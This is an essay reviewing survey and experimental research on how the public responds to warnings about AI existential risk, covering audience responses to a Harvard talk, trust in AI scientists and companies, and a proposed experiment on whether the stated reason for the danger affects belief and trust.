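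The method compares messages with one another, so one theme had to come last even if all eighteen messages would have led people to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one could lower its score considerably. Without a message about an AI therapist, mental health would have averaged about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Trippenbach and most of his co-authors work for groups that campaign on AI or run campaigns, and they favour talking about everyday harms. Still, the result fits the polls in which few voters put AI among their top issues even when they think it could end humanity.

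People who hear a longer argument may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

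About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and their mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Previous familiarity, by their own account | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
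| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two of the ten, and two people who change their minds at random will both lower their estimates a quarter of the time. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the argument impresses only people who don't know its flaws. The other eight experts didn't change their estimates, perhaps because they already knew the material. All the groups started with similar estimates, so greater familiarity had not made people less worried before the event.

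The newcomers' response is also hard to interpret. Their confidence rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour on a subject they had barely heard of. They may have understood the argument, deferred to the speaker or felt that they ought to agree. Kestin and Soares did not survey them again, so nobody knows whether their new opinions lasted. The audience was also far from typical, since its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

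Some critics object to extinction stories because they think these distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about benefits. A control group read no headlines.

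The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines distracted them from those harms. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

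*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, cites the study as support for a general rule that one worry about AI doesn't crowd out another. The evidence doesn't support a rule that broad, since reading five headlines is very different from following the news for years. But the study does make it unlikely that a single alarming article about extinction stops readers from caring about bias or jobs.

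### Distrust of the argument and distrust of the speaker

People can reject a warning because they think the argument is bad or because they distrust the speaker's motives. The main risk of simplified stories is that people will think the argument is bad. With AI, distrust of the speaker's motives seems to be more common.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Between about 1,500 and 1,700 American adults answered each survey. These are some of the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score is more favourable:

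| | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

People rate AI scientists about a quarter of a point lower than scientists in general for competence, but more than half a point lower for trustworthiness and shared values. They seem to doubt AI scientists' intentions and caution more than their knowledge. If so, a more rigorous argument won't do much to win them over. Politics explained little of these lower ratings in early 2025, when liberals and conservatives were only 0.28 points apart in their overall view of AI scientists, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. The two sides have moved apart since early 2025 in how much they worry about AI.

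AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. People with such doubts may find warnings about AI *more* believable, because if they think AI scientists are careless, they will readily believe that AI could go wrong.

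Opinions of the companies are lower still. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Distrusting the people who build AI doesn't prevent people from worrying about it. Since 74 and 73 add up to 147, at least 47% of Americans must both distrust the leaders and worry about human survival. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% both distrust the leaders and want independent standards.

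People may be suspicious of the motives of those who warn about AI. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. He says decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice.

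Whether someone's reasons for worrying matter depends on what they ask others to take on trust. A proof is equally valid whoever wrote it, so readers can check Turner's theorems without knowing who pays him. Outsiders can't check a chief executive's claim that an unreleased model frightened its developers, so it matters a great deal whether the executive is also trying to raise money. Many warnings can be only partly checked. Anyone can follow the argument that power is useful for most goals, but most people have to rely on somebody else's judgement of how likely real AI systems are to seek it.

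This also limits how much a better argument can increase trust. Someone who thinks the warnings are advertising won't change their mind on learning that the danger comes from AI gaining power rather than from scarce electricity. They might listen to a person with nothing to sell, or to an independent inspector who had seen the company's tests.

### An experiment that changes only the reason

None of these experiments gave people different reasons for the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues compared different dangers, as did Hoes and Gilardi, and everyone in the Harvard experiment heard the same talk. So these experiments can't show whether a warning based on scarcity earns more or less trust than one based on power.

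A fairly simple experiment could test whether it matters why people are worried. Everyone would read the same university researcher's warning that AI might permanently disempower humanity. Half would be given the reason that AI will need the energy and land we depend on, and the other half that power is useful for almost any goal. Half of each group would then read an article showing that energy is likely to become plentiful. Finally, everyone would say how likely they thought the danger was and how knowledgeable and honest the researcher seemed.

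| What the article about energy does | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Lowers belief in the danger much more among people who read about scarcity | The simple story persuades people only until they hear the objection |
| Also lowers their opinion of the researcher much more | The simple story costs trust |
| Has the same small effect on both groups | People weren't relying on the reason they read |

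The researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the article's effects on the two groups. Hoes and Gilardi's first two experiments each had about that many people in total.

The test would be unfair if it attacked only one of the reasons. Other participants should read an objection to the argument from power, such as Thorstad's point that money would be useful to him but he still wouldn't rob a bank. Replacing the university researcher with the head of an AI company for some participants would also help, because people may see the same flaw as an honest mistake by the researcher but a sales trick by the executive.

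The researchers should also ask which policies participants support, and ask again a month later, when many may have forgotten the reason and remember only that AI is dangerous. If the two groups still wanted different remedies, such as more power stations in one and a reliable off switch in the other, the reason would have mattered even if neither version had reduced trust in the speaker.
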